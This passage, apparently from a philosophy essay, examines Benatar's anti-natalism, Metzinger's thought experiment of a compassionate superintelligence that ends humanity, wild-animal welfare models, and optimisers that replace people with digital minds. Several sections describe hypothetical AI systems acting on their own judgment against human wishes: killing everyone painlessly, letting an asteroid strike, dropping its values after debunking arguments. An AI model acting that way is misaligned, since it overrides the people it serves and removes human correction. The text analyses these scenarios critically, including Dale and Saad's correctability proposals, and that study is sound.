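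In the first row, never existing is better. In the second, Benatar thinks it is no worse, because nobody misses the pleasure. He concludes that coming into existence is a harm whenever the life contains any pain, and accepts that even a life of bliss with a single pinprick would be worse than never existing. Unlike the machine's argument in Metzinger's scenario, his does not require most lives to contain more suffering than joy, although he argues separately that they are much worse than people think.

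The main objection is that Benatar judges absent pain and absent pleasure by different standards. If absent pain can be good even if nobody benefits, absent pleasure should be bad even if nobody misses it. If absent pleasure is merely "not bad" because nobody misses it, absent pain should be merely "not good". Under either consistent standard, a sufficiently happy life could be better than no life.

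Benatar replies that his claim about absent pain and absent pleasure explains several things most people already believe, including the Asymmetry between creating miserable people and creating happy ones. It would also explain why we find it odd for a couple to have a child for the child's sake, but not odd for them to avoid having one for the child's sake. Similarly, we may regret having created someone who suffers, but we don't feel sorry for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

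Benatar also gives an analogy with two men. One often gets ill but recovers quickly, and the other never gets ill but would recover slowly if he did. Quick recovery is good for the first man, but the second is no worse off without it. Benatar thinks that, similarly, pleasure is good for people who exist, but someone who never exists is no worse off without it. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because quick recovery is useful only as a remedy for illness, while most people think pleasure is good even when it does not remove anything bad.

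His appeal to common beliefs is stronger, but those beliefs may have other explanations. One is that we have stronger duties to avoid harming people than to benefit them. Benatar answers that many people who accept duties to benefit others still see no duty to create happy people. Someone who holds the total view can deny the common belief and say there is a reason to create happy people. Benatar's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who share all these intuitions and can't explain them another way. Even they may find it easier to give up one of the intuitions than to accept that a pinprick can outweigh a life of bliss.

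### Dying out and being extinct

If the system persuaded everybody, humanity would die out. Whether that would be bad depends partly on how it happened. Most philosophers agree that extinction would be bad if it involved great suffering or cut lives short. Suppose instead that everyone freely decides not to have children after hearing honest arguments, and the last person dies in comfort about 120 years later.

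Jan Narveson, who was neutral about making happy people, held that extinction is bad only because of what it does to the people who live through it. On this view, nothing bad would have happened, because nobody would have died early or gone without children they wanted.

Others think extinction involves a further loss, even if it comes about gently. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Parfit thought the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% of people dying. On the total view, the loss is the welfare of future people. The astronomer Carl Sagan once estimated that there could be 500 trillion of them over the next ten million years. Other philosophers point to the art that would decay, or to the science that nobody would finish.

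On a third view, extinction would be better than continuing to exist. Most people who hold it, including Benatar, still object to killing and want humanity to end by people not having children. Not all of them think an empty world would be good, since something can be better than the alternative and still be bad. The German pessimist Eduard von Hartmann argued in the nineteenth century that people should keep developing science and civilisation until they found a way to end all life in the universe. Metzinger's machine comes close to what Hartmann hoped for.

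A superintelligence could make the voluntary ending easier. One practical objection to that ending is that the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after them. Benatar suggests phasing it, with some people continuing to have children for a while. A superintelligence could perhaps care for the old itself. Sidgwick would still object to the ending, even if the last people were perfectly comfortable.

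### Whether the machine would kill

The machine may not share anti-natalists' opposition to killing. Metzinger describes its goal as becoming an "efficient minimizer" of suffering. Killing everyone suddenly and painlessly would involve almost no suffering, since the dead, like people who never existed, do not suffer, whereas letting everyone now alive die naturally would involve another century of illness and grief.

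Respecting our interests may not stop the system from killing us, even though most of us want to live, because Metzinger counts the urge to go on living as our deepest bias. If the system may discount this urge when it decides whether there should be more people, it needs a separate reason to respect it when it decides what to do with the people who are already here. A right not to be killed would be such a reason, but somebody would have to add it to the six steps. The headline of Metzinger's German version, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (2017), means "The compassionate superintelligence that creates evil".

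Human anti-natalists have had a similar argument among themselves. "Efilists" (from "life" spelt backwards) want all sentient life to end, which raises the question of whether humans should kill other sentient beings before dying out themselves. According to *Better never to kill?*, most anti-natalists, including Benatar, find the idea abhorrent.

The machine could also let humanity die without killing anyone, for example by not deflecting an asteroid. The forum post *when has the world ever been net positive* distinguishes active extermination from standing by, but adds that ignoring a preventable risk is also a choice. A rule against killing would therefore not be enough to protect us from a powerful system that thought our extinction was best.

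### Evolution and the love of life

Metzinger describes existence bias as making survival our default goal whenever we are uncertain, and he compares it to what the Buddha called *bhava-taṇhā*, the craving for existence. Evolution plausibly gave us such a craving, since animals that did not care about staying alive would have left fewer descendants. But he also needs to show that the craving makes us wrong about whether life is good.

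Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an evolutionary debunking argument. If natural selection shaped some of our values, and natural selection does not track moral truth, the argument goes, then those values are unjustified. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give an example. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You should stop trusting your belief, but you have not learned that it is false. Similarly, if existence bias explains why we think life is good, we lose one reason for optimism, but life may still be good, and the argument does not justify pessimism.

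The evolutionary argument also seems to apply to pain. Evolution gave us pain for much the same reason it gave us a love of life, since animals that ignored injuries tended to die. It may even have made pain stronger than the danger warrants, because missing a meal usually harms an animal less than failing to notice a predator. This could support Metzinger, because it would mean that creatures suffer more intensely than they enjoy themselves. But it could equally mean that evolution has exaggerated our sense of how urgent pain is, in which case we should trust that sense less and the third premise would be weaker.

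Metzinger could answer that we don't need an evolved belief to tell us that pain is bad, because anyone in pain can feel that it is. The same argument would also protect our view of pleasure from debunking, since anyone enjoying a meal can feel that it is good. The wish to live on regardless of how life feels is still open to doubt. Existence bias could partly explain why only a small number of locked-in patients wanted euthanasia, but it matters much less for evidence about how pleasant people's days are.

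Metzinger rejects moral truths, so he can't complain that evolution has led us away from them. He needs another standard by which the love of life is a mistake, and the natural candidate is what we would think after reflection. Dale and Saad discuss theories on which moral facts depend on the attitudes that would survive reflection. They give the example of someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up this belief after learning how it evolved. People might also give up the love of life after learning where it came from, or they might keep it, as they keep loving their children after reading about the evolution of parental care. If they kept it, calling it a bias would be misleading.

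### What an AI should do with a debunking argument

Dale and Saad mainly worry about what happens when an AI accepts an argument like this. A system that behaves well may change its values after thinking about where human values come from. Hiding such arguments from it would probably not work, because their premises occur in many places in its training data and a capable system could reconstruct them. It might even notice that someone had hidden the arguments and conclude that they must be good.

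Training an AI to accept only some of these arguments is also risky. It might learn that we should stop favouring our own species because this preference comes from tribal instincts. It might then apply the same reasoning to friendship and family, which also come partly from those instincts. The AI could also look for arguments that would replace its values with ones that are easier to satisfy.

Dale and Saad conclude that AIs should err on the side of changing their values too little, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly will not make a dangerous AI safe. They want people to be able to correct such systems, and they suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that acts only when agreement is high.

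They sketch a test with three copies of GPT-4. One might be a utilitarian, another might believe in strict moral duties, and the third might follow common sense. The experimenters would give them invented evidence that our belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to any moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If all three voted to kill, the parliament would have failed.

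A parliament like this would probably have stopped Metzinger's machine from acting, because one dissenting member could block the decision. But the approach assumes that acting is riskier than waiting. Someone who accepts Metzinger's premises would say that waiting does harm, since well over a hundred million children are born each year. This does not defeat the case for waiting, because people can still stop having children later if Metzinger's argument proves sound, whereas extinction is permanent.

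### Who decides what counts as ethics

Lukas Gloor challenges the first premise, that the machine is a moral authority, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*. He wrote it for the blog of CLR, a group that studies how best to reduce suffering. He has some sympathy with the machine, because he thinks there are many reasons to put reducing suffering above creating happiness and that the concept of existence bias has merit. But he objects that looking only at suffering and happiness leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

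Gloor's main argument is that "ethics" is underspecified. People who build a machine to work out what is ethical have to tell it what they mean by the word. They may not have a precise meaning in mind, and different people may mean different things. Gloor borrows a comparison from the writer Brian Tomasik, who says that expecting AI to solve ethics is like expecting mathematics to solve it, since the result depends on what people put in.

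Letting the machine learn from examples does not avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose and label the examples. Take a couple who want a second child but worry about how happy the child will be. If the machine infers their values from their behaviour and they have the child, it will conclude that they value having children. Gloor points out that a machine built this way could never discover that people are biased, because it treats whatever they choose as what they value. If it instead estimates what the couple would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it needs a way to resolve the conflict between their hopes and their worries. Some of the many ways to do this favour having the child, while others do not.

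Metzinger's outcome is therefore possible only if the makers set up the inquiry so that it could end in a conclusion most people vehemently reject. Gloor thinks we might accept such a conclusion if the machine could persuade us, by honest argument, that it followed from what we care about on reflection. If it could not, we would have to decide whether to trust the way we had set up the machine or our own view that the outcome is unacceptable. Someone who trusted their own view could say that the machine had only worked out an interpretation of human values chosen by its makers, without really investigating the values themselves.

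Whether people accept its argument is not a reliable test of whether the machine is right. If they have an existence bias, they may reject a sound argument, and a superintelligence might be able to argue convincingly for many different conclusions. One could try to remove the bias, perhaps through meditation or a drug, and ask people again, but they would disagree about whether the treatment had corrected a mistake or replaced their values.

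Gloor uses the thought experiment to ask what instructions we would give the machine. We could rule out the anti-natalist verdict in advance and treat the preference for continuing to exist as something no argument may overturn. Or we could let the machine correct us, knowing that it might reach this verdict. Past generations had moral blind spots, which is a reason to stay open to correction. But if there is no fixed direction of moral progress, an open-ended inquiry could arrive at a result unrelated to what we now mean by ethics. Gloor wants to give the machine some guidance without deciding everything for it, and admits the right amount is hard to find.

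The underspecification argument also applies to reassuring verdicts. If a machine told us to go on having children, its answer would also depend on how its makers had set it up, and we would probably be less inclined to check. A machine that only advises could at least show people which definitions of ethics lead to the anti-natalist conclusion.

For a system that acts, Gloor proposes a compromise with the broadest possible support among people with very different values. It should also lead to comparatively little suffering and include safeguards against catastrophic failure. The need for broad support most probably rules out ending all births. The compromise could allow Metzinger's second scenario if people with many different outlooks would regard the resulting world as close to a utopia. People who care most about suffering would have to accept some of it. Gloor thinks it would be very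 uncooperative of them to object if others want to go rock climbing, for example, which involves sore muscles and moments of fear.

He adds that a small mistake in a plan for utopia could leave the world much worse than if nobody had tried. Someone who wants to reduce suffering may therefore achieve more by preventing the worst futures than by aiming for a perfect one. Even a compromise with the broadest possible support would lack the consent of the future people whose births are in question.

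## Whether wild animals' lives are worth living

Wild animals can't rate their own lives, as a paralysed patient can, or tell Metzinger's machine that they disagree with it, as people can. We have to judge whether their lives are worth living from how long they live, what happens to them and how their nervous systems work. A superintelligence would probably affect them whatever its goal was, because it would use land and water. Estimates cited in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management* (Katz, 2025) put wild mammals, birds and bony fish at more than 1,000 for every person, and insects are far more numerous.

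The main writers on the subject measure the value of an animal's life as a hedonist would, by subtracting its suffering from its enjoyment. They disagree about whether the result is usually positive or negative.

### Most animals die young

A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a brood, and a scallop releases about two million at a time. If the population stays roughly the same size, only about one offspring per parent survives to replace it. The rest die, many very early, from hunger, disease or predators. Biologists call species that breed this way r-selected, and species that have few young and look after them, such as people and zebras, K-selected.

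In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Ng (1995) suggests that an animal that avoids starvation and mates probably has a good life on the whole, while one that dies before mating probably has a bad one. In many species the second group is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the first, so he concludes that suffering would predominate.

The numbers alone do not establish this. Many of the eggs never hatch, and an egg that never develops a working nervous system feels nothing. A larva that dies within a minute of hatching has little time to suffer. Animals that fail to mate do not always have bad lives either. Michelle Graham, a researcher at the nonprofit Wild Animal Initiative who discussed Ng's work at a conference, points out that most ants never reproduce because the queens do it for the colony.

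### Ng's model of how feelings evolved

Ng also gave a mathematical argument, which many later writers cited as proof that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment. It has five assumptions:

1. Enjoyment rewards an animal for doing what spreads its genes, and suffering punishes it for failing. The bigger the difference between how success and failure feel, the harder the animal tries.
2. Feelings use up energy and tissue. Ng thinks this is why we feel neutral most of the time.
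3. Each extra unit of feeling costs more than the one before.
4. Enjoyment and suffering are about equally expensive to produce.
5. For each animal that succeeds, *n* animals fail. The costs of suffering therefore arise *n* times for every time the cost of enjoyment arises.

The third assumption explains why evolution would produce suffering when it could have made animals feel wonderful after a success and merely all right after a failure. Suppose the strength of a feeling is the square root of the resources it uses. A difference of 20 points made entirely of enjoyment then uses 20 × 20 = 400 units. Ten points of enjoyment and ten of suffering make the same difference, but use only 100 units each.

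Let *E* be the enjoyment in one success, *S* the suffering in one failure, *C*ₑ and *C*ₛ the resources each uses, and *n* the number of failures per success. In Ng's model, evolution makes *E* + *S* as large as possible while keeping *C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ within a fixed limit. At the maximum, a small increase in *C*ₛ must add *n* times as much feeling as the same increase in *C*ₑ. Otherwise, moving resources from one to the other would raise *E* + *S*. Because returns diminish, extra resources can add that much suffering only if *S* is small, so each failure hurts less than each success pleases. Ng had not expected this result, and he called it a kind of fairness between species because animals that are very likely to fail suffer relatively little when they do.

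There are still *n* failures for each success. Ng argued from a diagram that their total suffering, *nS*, exceeds *E* whenever *n* is greater than 1. He called this result the Buddhist Premise.

### The mistake in the model

The argument stood for 24 years, until Ng and Zach Groff, a Stanford economics student, found that its last step doesn't follow. Groff and Ng (2019) explain in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* that diminishing returns guarantee that the suffering from each failure is less than the enjoyment from each success, but don't guarantee that the difference is small. If it is large enough, one survivor's enjoyment outweighs the suffering of all the animals that failed.

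The table compares three ways in which the strength of a feeling might depend on the resources an animal's body puts into it, for a species with eight failures per success. In all three, each extra unit of resources adds less feeling than the one before.

| Strength of feeling | Enjoyment of one success compared with suffering of one failure | Totals for one success and eight failures |
|---|---|---|
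| Cost to the power ¼ | 2 times as large | Suffering is 4 times enjoyment |
| Cost to the power ½ | 8 times as large | Suffering equals enjoyment |
| Cost to the power ¾ | 512 times as large | Enjoyment is 64 times suffering |

Suffering is sure to predominate only if returns diminish so fast that even the square of the feeling shows diminishing returns. Groff and Ng found no biological evidence on whether returns diminish that fast, and they do not think we have any useful intuition about it.

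They also tried a logarithmic curve, partly because perception often works that way. For example, people notice the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as easily as the difference between 100 and 110. The curve did not settle whether enjoyment or suffering is greater, because the balance depends on the budget and the number of failures. Suppose each animal has an average budget of 1.2 and the strength of a feeling is the natural logarithm of one plus its cost. With nine failures per success, the survivor's enjoyment is 2.4 and the failures' suffering adds up to 1.8. With 99 failures, enjoyment is 4.7 and suffering is 10.4. A bigger budget, which might represent more intense experience, also shifts the balance towards suffering. With a budget of 3 and nine failures, enjoyment is 3.0 and suffering is 7.2. For some other budgets, more failures shift the balance towards enjoyment.

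The corrected model therefore does not establish whether suffering or enjoyment predominates in nature as a whole. In a talk about the paper, Groff stressed that it does not show that enjoyment predominates and does not affect the simpler argument from early deaths. But he suspects that Ng's result influenced people who had never followed the mathematics. Groff (2019) notes in *How much do wild animals suffer* that academic and popular writers often support the claim that suffering predominates with several sources that all cite Ng.

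Some people have since drawn an optimistic lesson from the correction, which is that evolution reduces any suffering an animal is very likely to experience. Lukas Gloor, who also replied to Metzinger, argues against relying on this in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026). He finds the idea plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little use for an undamaged leg. But a sea turtle that survives its dangerous first weeks may need its limbs for another 50 to 80 years. Only the survivors reproduce, and pain helped them look after themselves for decades. There is no evolutionary advantage in pain starting only after the danger has passed, so the hatchlings that birds catch on the beach probably feel it in full.

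Hunger and fear are also a problem for the optimistic lesson. The pain of an injury is no longer needed once the animal has learned what to avoid, but hunger has to make the animal look for food now, and an animal that got used to being hungry would stop looking. Gloor adds that chronic pain from parasites or arthritis can persist under natural selection if the animal can still breed, while chronic bliss would be weeded out because a blissful animal would neglect to eat. These considerations favour pessimism, although he thinks the abstract reasoning on both sides is weak and that we would learn more by studying particular animals' lives.

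### How bad is a death in the wild?

In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009), an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Brian Tomasik argues without an evolutionary model that most wild animals probably experience more suffering than enjoyment. He would give up several years of life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild, and few wild animals live that long. He allows a possible exception for animals that live for more than about three years. The argument assumes that animals' lives before death are good, which he also doubts because of cold, hunger, disease and fear.

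Tomasik describes how a zebra takes five or six minutes to suffocate in a lioness's jaws, and how a bird with salmonella may weaken for days. Endorphins may dull the pain in some cases, but many animals go on struggling and screaming. He also argues that natural selection limits how bad ordinary life feels, because a traumatised animal functions poorly, but not how bad dying feels once death is certain. His case is strongest for small animals, because they far outnumber large ones, their adults live for weeks or months, and most of their young die within days or weeks.

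Like the people who value states of health for NICE, Tomasik has to guess what it is like to live in a condition he hasn't experienced. Paralysed patients could show that outsiders' guesses were often too pessimistic, but animals can't tell Tomasik whether his guesses are wrong. His answer also depends on how much he enjoys his own life and on a human fear of death that a minnow may not share.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, objects to judging a life by whether we would want to live it. Someone who doesn't want to be a rock star should not conclude that rock stars are miserable. The reply also calculates how bad a zebra's death would have to be to outweigh the good in its life. If the zebra lives for 25 years and takes six minutes to die, each of those minutes would have to be about 2.2 million times as bad as an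 average minute of its life was good. Excluding the third of its life that it spends asleep lowers the figure to about 1.5 million.

This is a good objection to treating a gruesome death as proof of a bad life, at least for an animal that reaches old age. It is much weaker for a tadpole that dies on its first day, with almost no ordinary life to set against its death. On such cases, the reply separately objects that Tomasik makes us picture a dying zebra and then reaches a conclusion about nature mainly by counting insects. It adds that he leaves out the pleasure of the lions, several of which may enjoy the meal for hours.

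In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit challenge the main evidence for the gloomy view and argue that many wild animals may have much better lives than people assume. Eating, playing, exploring and resting may all be pleasant, and they take up far more of an animal's time than dying does. Browning and Veit do not claim to have proved that nature is good on balance. They think that until scientists can measure welfare in the wild, both sides are relying on intuitions that could as easily support either view.

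The forum reply is more pessimistic about measurement. It gives the example of two friends who disagree about which of two oddly shaped containers holds more water. They can weigh the containers, find out who was right and guess better next time. Two people who disagree about how much a zebra suffers have no similar way to check. If that is true, even a superintelligence might never find out how much the zebra suffers, although this would depend on what it could learn about the link between brains and feelings.

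### A thousand hatchlings

Suppose that 1,000 fish hatch in a pond. Of these, 990 die within a day, each after suffering for an hour. The other ten live for 300 days and die painlessly. They are mildly content for ten hours a day, which counts as +0.5 an hour, and the rest of their time is neutral. Their total enjoyment is 10 × 300 × 10 × 0.5 = 15,000.

If an hour of dying counts as −5, the 990 deaths come to −4,950 and the total is +10,050. If it counts as −20, the deaths come to −19,800 and the total is −4,800. The total is zero at about −15, where an hour of dying is about 30 times as bad as a survivor's pleasant hour is good. Tomasik's answer would make the total much lower. If three years of life are worth giving up to avoid such a death, and an ordinary day of his is worth no more than a survivor's, one death counts as −5,475 and the brood's total is about −5.4 million.

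On all of these figures, each of the 990 has a life not worth living, and each survivor, at +1,500, has a life well worth living. So people who disagree about the total may still agree about which fish have lives worth living. They disagree about how bad the short lives are and whether ten good lives can make up for them.

A superintelligence could settle some of the questions that matter for the total. One is how long dying takes. It could follow every fish in the pond, which no biologist can do, and find that most of them die in minutes. It could also find out when hatchlings begin to feel anything. Tomasik cites a European report on animals used in experiments, which says that the age at which pain begins depends on how well developed a species is at birth, and on whether it grows in an egg or in its mother. Findings like these can change the sign:

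| What the superintelligence finds | Total if an hour of dying is −5 | Total if it is −20 |
|---|---|---|
| All the hatchlings can feel, and dying takes an hour | +10,050 | −4,800 |
| Only half of those that die could feel anything | +12,525 | +5,100 |
| All can feel, and dying takes two hours | +5,100 | −24,600 |

It is harder to tell which species can feel at all, and the answer matters even more. Tomasik estimates that there are about 10¹⁸ insects. If we multiply that number by a 1% chance that they suffer, insects count for as much as 10¹⁶ animals that certainly suffer, or more than a million for every person alive. He admits that insects would count for less if the intensity of a feeling depended on how much nervous tissue produces it.

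Behaviour is uncertain evidence of whether an animal feels anything. A goose appears to be caring for her egg when she rolls it back to the nest with her bill, but geese also retrieve beer bottles, and if somebody takes the egg away halfway through, the goose completes the motion without it. Ng warns against concluding that she feels nothing, since people also do many things automatically. He suggests that a species is conscious if its members can choose flexibly between responses. A superintelligence could test every species for flexibility, but it would still need a reason to think that flexibility indicates feeling. Ng treats that link as an axiom that needs further scrutiny.

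### What it would have to be given

The superintelligence might learn a lot about how strongly a fish wants to avoid something. It could offer the fish food in a place where it gets a mild shock and see how much food it takes for the fish to accept the shock. Such choices could be what matters if a desire theory is right, but if hedonism is right they are only evidence of how the fish feels, and a strong urge might come with a faint feeling. In any case, the fish cannot choose between an hour of dying and 40 hours of contentment, because it would not understand the offer.

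Brain anatomy leaves a similar gap. In the forum reply's example, we learn that the part of a zebra's brain associated with pleasure is a fifth the size of ours. We couldn't conclude that its greatest pleasure is a fifth as great as ours, because nobody can feel what the zebra feels and check. Perhaps a good enough theory of consciousness would let the superintelligence read −20 off a brain in the same units as +0.5. It would still need to know whether a unit of pain counts for as much as a unit of pleasure. Somebody who gives pain four times the weight of pleasure could accept a measurement of −5 and still count it as −20.

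The optimiser would also need to know whether dying early is bad for a fish apart from the pain. Some people think it is, because the fish loses the life it might have had. If each early death counts for a further −11, the total falls from +10,050 to −840. Others would say the sum already includes this loss, because the 990 fish that die early add no enjoyment to it. They could add that the pond only has food for ten, so most of the dead fish would not have had 300 good days anyway.

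The result also depends on the rule for adding lives up. On a person-affecting view with the Asymmetry, the ten happy lives add nothing to the total, so the brood scores −4,950 even on the mild estimate of how bad dying is, and it would be better if the eggs had never hatched. The total view gives +10,050 for the same fish. An indirect instruction would not avoid these choices, because whoever wrote it would have to specify whether animals have wishes to extrapolate or matter only as far as people care about them.

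### Predicting what an intervention would do

Suppose the superintelligence has all of this and concludes that the pond would be better with fewer deaths. It still has to know what will happen if it interferes. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, the philosophers Delon and Purves (2018) accept that suffering in the wild gives us a reason to prevent it. But they argue that, given how ecosystems work, we have no reason to predict that a large intervention would reduce suffering rather than make it worse. They discuss two proposals that use gene editing and raise doubts about both.

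A superintelligence could do harm by intervening in a pond. If it removed the pike that eat the hatchlings, more hatchlings might starve, which could take days. Removing the hatchlings instead would starve the pike. Either change might also affect the birds that feed at the pond and the insects in the next valley.

This argument concerns what people can currently predict, so much greater predictive power would answer a good part of it. Delon and Purves say the way forward is to develop models of how interventions affect biodiversity, ecosystem function and animals' wellbeing. A system with tested models of this kind would have the justification they ask for.

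But interventions would be hard to test. A superintelligence could try one in a few isolated ponds, but it might learn little about an ocean that way, and a genetic change that spreads by itself might not stay in the pond. Its models would also have to predict welfare, not just numbers of fish. If it does not know whether an hour of dying is −5 or −20, it could forecast the number of hatchlings perfectly and still not know whether emptying the pond is an improvement.

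For some interventions this doesn't matter. Suppose the fish laid enough eggs for 500 hatchlings instead of 1,000, and ten still survived. The total would rise from +10,050 to +12,550 if an hour of dying is −5, and from −4,800 to +5,200 if it is −20. Treating the paralysed patient's cramps was likewise an easy decision because it was better on every theory.

Ng had this kind of change in mind. He found that in the standard equations for competing species, each population's long-run size depends on the available resources and not on how fast it breeds. Lower birth rates could therefore prevent a huge number of early deaths without leaving fewer adults. Real ecosystems may not follow the equations, and the animals that eat hatchlings would have less food. Ng asked people who would never interfere with nature to consider, "What if we were one of the suffering species?", but he thought such measures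 would need huge advances in science and did not advocate acting soon.

Others are looking for changes worth making even now. In *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), Katz tries to reconcile a duty to help wild animals with the widespread worry about side effects. Katz argues that wildlife managers, who already make decisions about animals' lives, could reduce natural suffering while still pursuing conservation if they choose interventions with unusually low risk relative to their benefit.

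### Why it may be worth waiting

An optimiser might act before it was sure. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to −20 being the right value for an hour of dying, and a 20% probability to −5. One brood a year then has an expected value of 0.8 × −4,800 + 0.2 × 10,050 = −1,830. An empty pond has a value of 0, so a system that only compares the two values would empty the pond immediately.

This ignores what the system might learn. Suppose that ten years of research would show which figure is right. Waiting means ten more broods, with a total expected value of −18,300. But there is a 20% chance that the research will save a pond worth +10,050 a year, which adds 2,010 to the expected value of every later year. If the pond would otherwise last more than about nine years after the research ends, waiting is better, even though the system assigns an 80% probability to the pond being bad.

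The research might also reveal a third option besides keeping the pond as it is or emptying it, such as a way to halve the number of hatchlings. Katz makes a related point about real interventions. He favours caution because a change that nobody can reverse may rule out better ways of helping wild animals later, even though he thinks the severity of suffering in nature makes the matter urgent and so weakens the usual arguments for caution.

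Waiting is worth less if there is nothing to learn. If the forum reply is right that nobody can ever check how much an animal suffers, ten years of research would not settle the question, and hatchlings would have died in the meantime with nothing gained. The same is true if the remaining disagreement is about values and nobody will change their mind. A system that understood ecosystems perfectly might have less reason to wait than we do, but only if it were right that its remaining doubts could not be resolved.

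Gloor thinks that even people convinced that suffering predominates should not campaign to destroy the rainforest. He cites irreversibility, unpredictable side effects, and the danger of acting alone on a view that most people reject. A superintelligence could reduce the side effects, but its power would make acting alone more dangerous. It might also be able to undo some of its mistakes. If it kept the DNA of everything in the pond and knew enough about how the species lived together, it could perhaps put them back.

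Spreading wildlife may be harder to undo. Tomasik fears that our descendants will make other planets habitable, or fill simulated worlds with sentient creatures, without much thought for the animals. He also worries about directed panspermia, which means sending microbes to a lifeless planet so that life can evolve there. Asher Soryl and Anders Sandberg examine the ethics of this in *To Seed or Not to Seed* (2025), where the welfare of any animals that might evolve is a central concern. If life took hold on a planet many light years away, the senders might have no way to stop it, and they could not choose which animals evolved or whether anything sentient did.

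If −5 and −20 are equally likely, a brood like the one in the pond has an expected value of +2,625, so an optimiser that adds up expected welfare could still start as many ponds as possible. Once again, this leaves out the value of first finding out which figure is right. Waiting ten years would forgo 26,250 in expected welfare, but would then avoid a 50% chance of creating −4,800 a year. Waiting would be better if the new ponds were going to last for more than 11 years, and life on a new planet might last for billions. Gloor adds that even people who think nature contains more happiness than suffering could find better uses for the future than copying evolution elsewhere.

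Delay is also easier to justify here than for the pond, where existing fish go on dying painfully while the system decides whether to empty it. A lifeless planet contains nobody who suffers or misses out while the system decides whether to send the microbes.

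## Replacing people with happier digital minds

An optimiser maximising welfare on a lifeless planet would probably have better options than sending microbes, such as covering the planet with computers that run digital minds. These minds would exist as software and might have experiences that matter morally. If they would be much happier than we are, the same reasoning applies to Earth. Metzinger's machine concludes that nobody should come after us, but an optimiser with a different goal could conclude that happier digital minds should replace us.

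### Why digital minds might gain more

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The term replaces Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from whatever we give up that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built computer could be conscious, and list nine ways in which a digital mind might do better than a human one.

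Some of the reasons for replacing people with digital minds concern resources. Anyone with spare hardware can copy a program quickly, while a human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to bring up. A digital mind also needs no housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

Digital minds could also run faster than human brains. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. On the total view, this adds less value than it seems to, because running a mind twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, which could have run a second mind instead. Speed matters more to people who care only about beings that already exist, since one of those beings gets the extra years.

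Digital minds could also feel more pleasure than we do. Evolution gave us boredom and tolerance, which dull our pleasures, but a designer could leave them out. Evolution may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an injury can do an animal far more harm than a missed meal. Shulman and Bostrom think engineered minds could have pleasures as intense as the worst torments, and perhaps some that no human brain can produce. This argument is much more speculative than the argument from cost.

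A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates one mind that gains more than a person does with a crowd of minds that gain more in total. This difference doesn't matter on the total view, but it does if claims belong to individuals. A million digital minds, each as happy as you, may then have no stronger claim than yours, because each is compared with you separately.

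### From cheap minds to replacement

Hong (2024) assumes in *Group prioritarianism* that the resources for one happy person could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much welfare. If the person has a welfare of +10, each digital mind has +1,000, so replacing the person would raise total welfare from 10 to 10,000. Replacing eight billion such people would raise it from 80 billion to 80 trillion.

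On the total view, the ratio need not be so large. Replacing people improves the world if digital minds produce even slightly more welfare from the same resources, provided little welfare is lost in the switch. Putting the digital minds on other planets would not save us, because the optimiser could produce still more welfare by using Earth as well. If it kept improving the design, it would end up turning everything within reach into utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much welfare as possible per unit of resources.

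The optimiser would not need to be sure that digital minds feel anything. If it thinks the probability is 1%, replacing one person yields an expected welfare of +100, ten times that person's own. Any probability above 0.1% is enough to favour replacement. If it replaced everyone and the minds turned out to feel nothing, no welfare would be left. As with the new ponds, it would be better to find out first, if anyone can, because waiting a thousand years would use up only a ten-millionth of a ten-billion-year future.

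Several rivals of the total view also favour replacing people with happier digital minds. Hong imagines a future in which 100 people use all the universe's resources, then swaps them one at a time for ten digital minds each. If every swap improves the world, the final world, with no people left, is the best. On the average view, every swap is an improvement because it raises average welfare. The same is true under prioritarianism, which gives a gain more weight the worse off the person who gets it. If a life counts for the square root of its welfare, the person at +10 counts for about 3.2 and the ten digital minds for about 316. Each swap is an improvement even under a rule that ignores all welfare above the human maximum, because ten minds at the maximum are better than one. It is also an improvement on a critical-level view, unless the level is set well above even the digital minds' welfare,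 in which case every human life counts as a loss.

### What the optimiser would build

A hedonist optimiser would build minds that feel intense pleasure and never tire of it. They might have no friends or plans, if these took up hardware that could produce more pleasure.

A desire theory has stranger implications. Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or wants a particular red button to be pressed at least once. Such a mind takes almost no resources to satisfy, and it may not need to be conscious. Refusing to count silly wants, as some philosophers do with the mathematician who counts blades of grass, would not avoid the problem, because a designer could give the mind respectable wants, such as love and knowledge, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

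Making a digital mind's wants stronger is harder than making them easy to satisfy. In standard decision theory, multiplying all of a mind's utilities by a thousand changes none of its decisions, so you can't tell from its behaviour alone that it wants things more than you do. Somebody has to choose a common scale to compare the strength of its wants with yours.

Under an objective list theory, minds fare better if they make discoveries, keep up deep friendships for thousands of years and never do wrong. The table shows how extreme minds designed for one theory would rate under the others.

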